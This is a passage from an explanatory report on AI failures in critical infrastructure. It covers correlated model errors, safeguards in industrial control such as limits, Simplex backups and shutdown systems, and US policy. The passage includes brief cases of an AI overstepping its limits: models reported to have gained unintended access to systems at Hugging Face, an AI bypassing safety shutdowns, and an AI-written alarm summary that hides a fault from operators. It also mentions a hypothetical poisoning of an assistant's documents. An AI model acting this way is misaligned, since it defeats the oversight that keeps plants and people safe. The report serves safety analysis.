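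Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. However, more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs can outvote. Voting could not remove errors that most of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Language models' shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google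 and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job. Each employer picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the applicants the models rejected were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

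Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do. For example, if some questions are hard, models will fail on them together without having influenced each other. This objection matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to an operator because, as Knight and Leveson put it, in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

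*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This figure has a similar problem. Each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so some of the correlation is built into the measure. The study also tested models that are now old.

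Comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs had predicted only 2.1 percent. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, so an operator comparing several models might have noticed that they disagreed.

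Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

Shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, the overlap, meaning the share of false claims that both accept, would be 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, the overlap would be 9.8 percent, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower it only to 8.2 percent. Accuracy matters much more than diversity in this example, since halving each model's error rate at the original correlation would lower the overlap to 4.2 percent.

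Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the models' judgments another way, shared errors were slightly higher across families than within them.

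### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nothing unusual happens.

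In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm either ranks the applicants itself or uses a more accurate algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm chooses second often has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would have had an independent opinion about who was best. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which both firms prefer to use it but would hire better people on average if neither did.

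The closest parallel in infrastructure is competition for a scarce resource, such as several utilities trying to buy the same backup power. The result does not apply to a model that gives 100 utilities the same wrong switching step, because the utilities are not competing. The result also proves only that the loss is possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

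### Warnings from financial authorities

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. In 2024 the Board named dependence on outside suppliers and the small number of those suppliers as key vulnerabilities in the use of AI. A year later, the Financial Stability Board (2025) reported that authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage. According to its full report, dependence on suppliers was particularly hard to track because of limited data and a lack of transparency. PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI* notes that the concern covers specialised hardware and cloud services as well as the models.

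Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and is governor of the Bank of England, warned in August about the risks from the most advanced AI (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (reported by Martin, 2026, in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He was mainly worried about cyberattacks rather than ordinary errors.

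In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that an outage at a major AI supplier could disrupt many firms if they could not switch quickly. In the Bank's 2024 survey, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all the model suppliers firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. For cloud services, the top three accounted for 73 percent.

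Figures for the wider market are weaker evidence. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 percent of what companies spent on using language models through programming interfaces. That estimate is a year old and does not report infrastructure separately. Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 about American dependence on a few cloud companies, and they see investment in AI concentrating in a similar way.

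Market shares can also hide dependence, because many operators buy a finished product from an integrator. A utility that buys assistants from three integrators may not know that all three run on the same model.

### Is a shared model still worth having?

Many customers test a shared model, and its developer can fix a fault once for all of them, as Microsoft did with Copilot. Suppose this makes the shared model ten times as reliable as separate ones, so that all 100 operators fail together once in 1,000 years. The average number of operator failures then falls from one a year to one every ten years. If simultaneous failures are no worse than separate ones, sharing is better. But if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, sharing does about five times as much harm on average, and the shared model would have to be 50 times as reliable as the separate ones to do no more harm than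 they do.

The harm from a shared model's failure depends on the service it supports. If a hundred clinics lose their note-taking assistant, doctors can write their own notes, but a hundred utilities on the same grid have much less to fall back on if they all disconnect the wrong lines. A provider can fix a shared model for all its operators at once, but a bad update can spread the same way, as CrowdStrike's did.

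Using models from different developers would reduce shared wrong answers less than operators might expect. Kim and colleagues compared models on two leaderboards and found that, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the other. A second developer helps much more with outages and unwanted updates, provided it does not rent the same cloud and the operator has already tested the second developer's model on the job.

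Diversity also costs money. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, though language models have greatly reduced that cost. The cost of checking has not fallen as much. An operator with two models has to test both, retest each when it changes, and have staff decide what to do when the models disagree. The second model may also be less accurate. Chen found that, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

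A backup that is not a language model may share fewer of the main model's weaknesses. A utility could check switching steps with a conventional simulator, or keep a manual procedure for days when the model is unavailable. The manual procedure will work only if staff practise it while the model is running normally.

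## Which designs limit the damage an AI error can do in industrial control?

The most dependable designs block a dangerous command whether or not anyone notices the error. Fixed limits, a simple backup controller and a separate shutdown system can all do this, as long as the AI cannot change them. Human approval is a weaker safeguard, because people often accept bad advice from a system that is usually right.

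### The layers of an industrial control system

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this model to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security agency and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Europe and New Zealand.

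| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data for models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Detecting local faults, balancing loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Screens and software for watching and adjusting one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems that coordinate production and store its records | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
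| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and company systems | Improving workflows, analysing exported plant data |

According to CISA, operators typically use narrow predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

Staff usually change a process by giving a controller a setpoint, the value it should maintain, such as a temperature of 180°C. The controller then adjusts the valves itself. A language model on an office computer could therefore move equipment if it had permission to change setpoints, so the level at which a model runs does not reliably indicate how much harm it can do.

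### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance is voluntary. Under its four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The guidance's strongest warning is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can generate plausible but false information. The guidance uses "safety" only for physical safety, so the warning does not cover a model that suggests a more efficient setpoint or schedules maintenance. The boundary can be hard to draw, however, because a schedule that postpones a pressure relief valve inspection is also a safety decision.

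CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they hold people responsible for physical safety whatever tools operators use. Operators should send data out of the operational technology (OT) network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch back.

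Operators may also acquire AI without choosing to, because some OT devices now have it built in. The guidance tells them to ask vendors for details of these features and for control over when they are on.

### Advice through a one-way link

A plant can send data to an AI system without letting anything back in. Software inside the OT network pushes sensor readings to a holding area outside it, and the AI reads them there. CISA prefers this arrangement because an attacker who takes over the AI system has no standing route into the plant. The arrangement also prevents an AI error from moving equipment directly, since an engineer who wants to follow the AI's advice has to enter the change by hand.

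But bad advice can still reach the plant through that engineer. The readings may also be several minutes old, so a recommendation can suit conditions that no longer exist. If attackers steal operational data that has been gathered in one place, they can plan a more precise attack. The separation lasts only until somebody adds a return connection to save retyping, so operators have to keep checking for one.

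### Human approval

Under a human-approval design, software holds each action the AI proposes until an authorised person accepts it. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish this from supervision, in which the AI acts unless a person intervenes. An error that the person misses takes effect under either design, but under supervision an error also takes effect if the person is not watching.

Human approval fails as a safeguard when people accept wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias. Most of the good evidence comes from medicine. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was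 correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

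Both groups in that trial had the same time limit, so the trial did not measure the effect of time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

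However, Rosbach and colleagues cite other studies in which people relied on automation less when they were short of time. When people see the advice may also matter. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to make their own judgment first. But a study cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that, under time pressure, people who saw the advice first decided faster and about as accurately. An operator could therefore require an independent judgment for switching that staff plan hours ahead, but may not have time for one in an emergency.

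There is less evidence from control rooms. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In two simpler emergencies, an AI assistant that identified the fault and listed the steps to fix it helped people react and recover faster. In the hardest emergency, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms, people with the assistant acknowledged more alarms but did not perform significantly better on any other measure. Filtering out unimportant alarms, which needed no AI assistant, reduced failures in that emergency. Because the comparison measured the effect of correct advice, it does not show whether participants would have noticed wrong advice.

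*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a more realistic setting, a replica of a power grid control room with 16 consoles. The experiment studied one person at a time because of COVID restrictions, so it cannot show whether a colleague would catch what that person missed.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. In the face-matching experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, but participants may have had little reason to check carefully because their mistakes had no consequences. A dispatcher whose mistake could black out a town has a much stronger reason to check. Still, none of these experiments supports the grid-switching example's assumption that reviewers miss only 2 percent of errors.

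A reviewer is more useful when they have information that the AI did not supply. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

### Limits on setpoints and rates of change

A controller can reject any setpoint outside a fixed range and limit how fast the process changes. Suppose a reactor runs at 180°C, and its controller accepts setpoints from 150°C to 200°C and changes the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute. If the AI sends a setpoint of 810°C, the controller rejects it. If the AI wrongly sends 198°C, the controller accepts it, but the reactor takes at least nine minutes to get there, and somebody may notice the error in that time.

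A fixed range does not adjust to the condition of the plant, so 198°C may be dangerous when the cooling is partly blocked. Two setpoints can also be safe separately but dangerous together, such as a high temperature and a low coolant flow. Narrower limits would catch more of these errors but might also block the right response to an emergency. Staff would then have a reason to switch the limits off and might forget to restore them.

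The limits need to be in equipment that the AI cannot reconfigure and that enforces them automatically. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically.

### A simple controller that takes over

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. A high-performance controller, which can be an AI, normally runs the process, and a simpler controller with verified behaviour serves as a backup. A monitor watches the process and switches to the backup when the AI is about to put the process in an unsafe state.

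The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres, the AI can raise the level by at most half a metre a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to close the inlet. The level could rise by a metre while the inlet closes, and by another half metre between checks if the monitor checks once a minute. The monitor therefore has to switch at 8.5 metres.

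That calculation is correct only while its assumptions hold. If someone installs a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the level could reach 11.5 metres even though the monitor and the backup both work as designed. A faulty level sensor could have the same effect.

Simplex also restricts the AI to the operating region from which engineers have certified that the backup can recover (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). If engineers estimate this region cautiously, the backup takes over more often than necessary and the plant loses some of the benefit of the AI. Jäger and colleagues enlarged the region for path-following robots by having the system choose among several backup controllers during operation. The system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. A related design,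 the safety filter, corrects the AI's commands instead of replacing the AI, but it can make the controls switch rapidly back and forth.

Simplex does not require anyone to prove that the AI is right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, since complete verification of realistic AI systems is not yet feasible. *GURU* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, with a rules engine that determines when validated conventional software should take over from them.

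*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share design faults, so a second copy of the AI would be a poor backup. The backup also needs a safe action to take. It can close the tank's inlet, but a power grid may have no equally simple action that is safe for every customer.

### A separate shutdown system

An independent safety shutdown system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. It acts only on measurements, such as the pressure in a vessel, regardless of why the AI issued a command. Engineers can assign it a safety integrity level without proving anything about the AI's error rate.

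A safety shutdown system fails if a part breaks, if it shares a sensor with the ordinary controls, or if technicians bypass it for maintenance and forget to reconnect it. An AI system with access to the shutdown settings could also create such a bypass, and CISA lists bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of using AI in operational technology. A shutdown system also cannot respond to harm that its sensors do not measure.

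Engineers estimate how well several safeguards work together with a layer of protection analysis. They multiply the yearly number of dangerous events by the chance that each safeguard fails:

Accidents per year = dangerous events per year × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

Suppose an AI sends one dangerous setpoint a year. An operator who sees the alarm fails to correct the setpoint 1 time in 10, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. That gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years.

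This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the same AI also writes the alarm summary that the operator reads. If it chose the dangerous setpoint because it wrongly decided that a temperature sensor was faulty, it may also leave that sensor's alarm out of the summary, and the operator would never learn that anything is wrong. An engineer can then no longer count the alarm response as a safeguard, and the estimate becomes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one in 100 years.

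The worst case is one in 100 years, which assumes that every dangerous setpoint comes with a misleading summary that keeps the operator from catching the error. The table shows the results if only some of them have such a summary.

| Dangerous setpoints with a misleading summary | Chance that the alarm response fails | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1,000 years |
| 20% | 28% | About 360 years |
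| 50% | 55% | About 180 years |
| All | 100% | 100 years |

Even a modest overlap removes most of the alarm's benefit. With a 20 percent overlap, accidents would be almost three times as frequent, even if the model were just as accurate and the equipment just as reliable as before.

The cheapest remedy is to keep a conventional alarm display that the AI does not filter, and to make sure operators still look at it. Having another developer's model write the summary would help less than it seems, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Fixed limits on setpoints are another possible safeguard. If they independently blocked nine in ten dangerous setpoints, the accident rate would return to one in 1,000 years even without the alarm.

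The shutdown system needs the same protection. If the alarm response no longer reduces the risk and the AI's error also disables the shutdown system in 1 case in 100, it is nearly twice as likely to fail, and an accident happens about once every 50 years.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator gives the AI more authority only after it has performed well with less authority. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to a realistic system that includes real control hardware, and only then to the working plant. The operator can also run the AI alongside the staff for several months, record what it would have done, and compare that with what the staff did.

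These trials have to judge the AI's recommended action as well as its diagnosis. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommends a response that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow reading. Its test framework checks each recommendation against the evidence, the AI's authority, the plant's procedures and the predicted physical effects. A recommendation that fails any check is ineligible, however well it does on the others. Advice to wait, verify or call someone can pass when the evidence is poor.

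ADMITBench also defines three levels of authority that could serve as stages. The AI would at first only advise, then propose limited actions for a person to approve, and finally propose actions within fixed operating limits. So far the framework covers only two types of plant, a reactor and a distillation column. Two of its four authors work at the company Refiant and the other two at Imperial College London.

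Staged rollout fails when the trial differs from later use. A trial in spring will not include a winter peak in demand, and rare errors may not appear. The AI may also change after the trial, when the developer replaces the model or an engineer connects a new tool. The operator should then return the AI to an earlier stage, although a manager who has reassigned the reviewers may be reluctant.

### Practised manual operation

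Staff need to be able to run the plant without the AI if it fails or they stop trusting it. This requires written procedures, working manual controls and enough trained people on each shift. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills needed for manual operation, and says operators should include AI failures in their emergency plans.

Manual operation can limit the length of a disruption, but it is usually too slow to prevent a fast accident. It also becomes less dependable the better the AI works, because staff get fewer chances to practise. Regular exercises with the AI switched off can counter this, but they cost money and make the plant less efficient. An exercise in calm conditions is also weak evidence of how staff would cope with several faults at once. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information impair human judgment in a crisis, which is also when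 conditions are most likely to differ from the AI's training data.

### What supports the case for bounded authority

Two papers from 2026 argue for restricting AI's authority in infrastructure generally. In one, Sharma and Pursiainen match the degree of human control to the task. They would let AI balance grid loads in milliseconds without approval, because people are too slow, provided other safeguards keep it safe. People would supervise predictive maintenance, approve each step in restoring service after a failure, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. This sensibly corrects the idea that human approval is always safer. But Sharma and Pursiainen argue from earlier research, EU law and technical standards, and their paper has no data comparing accidents or errors under the different arrangements.

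Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the term "bounded deployment" for AI that has deliberately limited permissions, connections and potential for harm, needs human approval, and has a way to undo its actions. They reviewed 226 sources, which gives their account of the problems a broader basis than Sharma and Pursiainen's. However, they classed 157 sources as relevant to new abilities for attackers and defenders but only 23 as relevant to failures that spread between systems, and they acknowledge that evidence on such failures is sparse. The counts reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how often these events occur.

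Thapa and colleagues also describe a plausible but hypothetical case in which a grid operator accepts an unsafe switching step from an AI assistant after an attacker has tampered with the assistant's documents. They conclude that bounded deployment should be the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. No experiment in the paper tests that conclusion, and they list the design of bounded deployments among six open research problems.

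## What has the United States asked of AI developers and infrastructure operators?

The federal government has asked both developers and operators to assess the risks of AI in infrastructure, but its general guidance is voluntary. Its more recent measures mostly concern the most capable models, not where operators use them. Montana requires operators to write a risk policy for some AI systems, though the law probably does not cover a chatbot that advises a control room.

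### The Homeland Security framework of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. Its members came from AI companies, chip and computing firms, government and civil society. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* says the board found that everyone in the AI supply chain needed clear guidance. DHS responded on 14 November 2024 with its Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure, which covers all 16 sectors the government counts as critical. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* quotes DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas as saying that industry was "intensely engaged" in the drafting, and reports that he left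 adoption up to companies.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, sorted the dangers of AI to critical infrastructure into three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong switching recommendation, belong in the last category.

DHS then ranked harms by scale. The lowest level is damage to a single asset that impairs service to a local population. The next is harm to a whole sector, for example when AI systems fail at energy or water utilities. Above that are harms that spread between sectors, such as a breakdown in supply chains. The highest level covers nationwide harm to safety or rights, and AI that significantly helps someone make or use weapons. Most developers' capability thresholds concern dangers like those at the highest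 level. DHS's lower levels also cover the local harm that a model's ordinary mistakes can cause, such as disruption to a town's water supply.

### What DHS asked of developers and operators

DHS asked cloud and computing providers to vet their suppliers and watch for unusual activity, civil society to help write standards, and the public sector to support safe adoption and develop oversight. Its requests to AI developers and to infrastructure owners and operators are the most relevant to assessing a particular use.

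| Area of responsibility | AI developers | Owners and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environments | Control access to models and data; plan for incidents | Secure existing IT systems |
| Responsible design | Design for security; evaluate whether models fit human values | Evaluate uses of AI and their risks; buy responsibly; add safety mechanisms and human oversight |
| Data governance | Respect privacy; promote good data and outputs | Protect customer data used to adapt models |
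| Safe deployment | Evaluate real-world risks and possible outcomes; validate the system's use; inform customers | Train staff; build a culture of safety |
| Monitoring | Watch for unusual or hostile activity; support independent assessments | Test periodically and after incidents; measure impact; share performance data; keep backup systems |

The two lists overlap in asking both groups to evaluate risk in real use and share what they learn. If a utility wanted a model to recommend switching steps, the developer would tell the utility about the model's known risks, and the utility would evaluate that use and later share data on how the model performed. Those exchanges could supply most of the information needed to calculate the expected loss.

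Nobody is responsible for that calculation. Baker McKenzie's summary includes no step at which developer and operator combine their assessments, and no party responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could study the risks to utilities in general while a utility studied its own procedures, and each could assume the other had measured how often the model gets switching steps wrong.

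DHS did not list separate responsibilities for integrators. It defined AI developers to include organisations that "enable access to AI models or applications", so a firm that sells a control-room assistant has the same responsibilities as the company that trained the model, even though it may know little about the training.

### Consequence without likelihood

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, CISA officials said that the framework addresses the level of an event's impact but not its likelihood (*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2024).

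GAO found the same problem in assessments required by Executive Order 14110, which gave the federal agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to report on AI risks in that sector. All 17 reports, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, described how the sector used AI or might use it, and 16 of them fully set out ways to reduce the risks. But only one identified how likely the risks were, and none measured likelihood and impact together. Seven reports only partly linked their safeguards to particular risks, and the other ten did not link them at all.

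The agencies blamed the short deadline, rapid changes in AI and a lack of data. DHS was also at fault because its template had not asked for likelihood. It agreed to fix this and planned to issue new guidance by 31 March 2025.

Ranking deployments by impact alone can show which ones to examine first. It is much less useful for choosing safeguards, because an agency can't tell from the ranking whether a safeguard prevents one accident every ten years or one every ten thousand years.

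### What became of the framework

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The revocation ended the order's requirement for sector assessments days before the second round was due at the end of that month. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The agencies still have a more general duty to assess risks to their sectors, which GAO traces to a law enacted in January 2021.

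The framework was advice, and companies can still follow it. Baker McKenzie's lawyers were unsure whether the advisory board would survive the change of administration, but thought the framework more likely to last because industry had done so much to shape it. There is little sign that federal policy still relies on either. Trump's 2026 order on AI and infrastructure security mentions neither, and the government's new guidance for infrastructure extends a different framework, published in 2023.

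### Federal measures in late 2026

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Model or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST infrastructure profile (in development) | Anyone building or using AI in infrastructure | No | Deployment |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, and developers who choose to take part | On agencies only | Mostly the model |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | No | The model |

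The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a profile that adapts the framework to critical infrastructure and covers office computing, operational technology and industrial control systems.

ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, gives examples of AI that NIST's profile might cover, including a system that optimises a process and, when conditions turn bad, loses performance gradually while alerting human supervisors. This requirement applies to a deployment, since whether a system can slow down safely depends on the equipment it runs. NIST has invited operators and others to comment as it develops the profile. The final version would fill an important gap if it explained how to estimate the likelihood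 of an error in a particular job.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It is mainly about cyberattack. Trump gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily work with government to find and repair software vulnerabilities. He also told them to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. This threshold is based on capability and would not change if a hospital or a power station started using the model.

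The order also encourages new deployments by directing CISA to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools include the most capable models "where appropriate". Such operators often have few specialists, so the tools may help them a lot. But a model that searches a utility's network for weaknesses may need extensive access to it, and a faulty security update can shut down the computers it is meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's did. The order does not call for any assessment of these risks.

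### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, the most capable models available. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

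The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

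Auditors will examine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The company therefore largely chooses the standard it is audited against. An auditor could find that every control works as intended without considering whether a water utility should let the model adjust its pumps.

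One commitment would help infrastructure operators directly. The companies promised to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's models gained this kind of unintended access at Hugging Face. The commitment should make break-ins by a developer's own models less likely, but it doesn't address the risk that a model gives a wrong answer to an authorized engineer.

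### State laws on developers

Several states have imposed binding safety duties on AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares New York's law with California's SB 53. New York's threshold for critical harm is $1 billion in damages or 100 deaths, compared with 50 deaths in California. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California gives them 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there may be an imminent risk of death.

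Both states define the harm by its consequences, but they cover developers based on the developers' spending or revenue and the computing power used to train their models. If a utility put a small, cheap model in charge of a dam, neither law would require anyone to assess it, no matter how many people lived downstream.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires audits. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most of the law's obligations fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and many do not begin until 2028.

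### Montana's duty on operators

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to operators. An organisation that lets a "critical artificial intelligence system" control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account NIST's AI framework or another recognised standard. One standard the act names, "ISO/IEC 4200", appears to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

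The duty is weak. The operator does not have to write the policy until after it deploys the system, so it can switch the AI on before anyone has considered what could go wrong. The act sets no deadline, names no regulator to read the policy and contains no penalty for failing to write one. A plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

The act's definition of a critical AI system matters even more for general-purpose models. The system must make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one, but the act does not define "consequential decision". It also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, answer questions or make recommendations, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. An assistant that recommends switching steps to a grid engineer would probably be exempt. An AI agent that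 opens the breakers itself might not be, because its purpose is to act. However, the failure of a system that only informs people can also have serious consequences, as when the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm program contributed to the 2003 blackout.

Montana's original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The legislature removed this requirement and kept only the written policy. The joint guidance on operational technology recommends a similar fallback.

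The act's main purpose is to protect the right to own and use computing tools, not to regulate infrastructure. State or local restrictions that infringe this right must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. One such interest listed in the act is requiring an AI-controlled facility to develop a risk policy. A Montana agency that wanted to require more than a policy, such as an independent test before deployment, might have to show that the requirement meets this standard.

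Other bills contain the same combination. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, lists the infrastructure policy among its compelling interests. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee has approved, would limit regulation of computing and require risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. Virginia's *House Bill No. 1521*, introduced in January 2026, would require similar policies and add provisions on enforcement and remedies.

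### Older rules for nuclear plants and the grid

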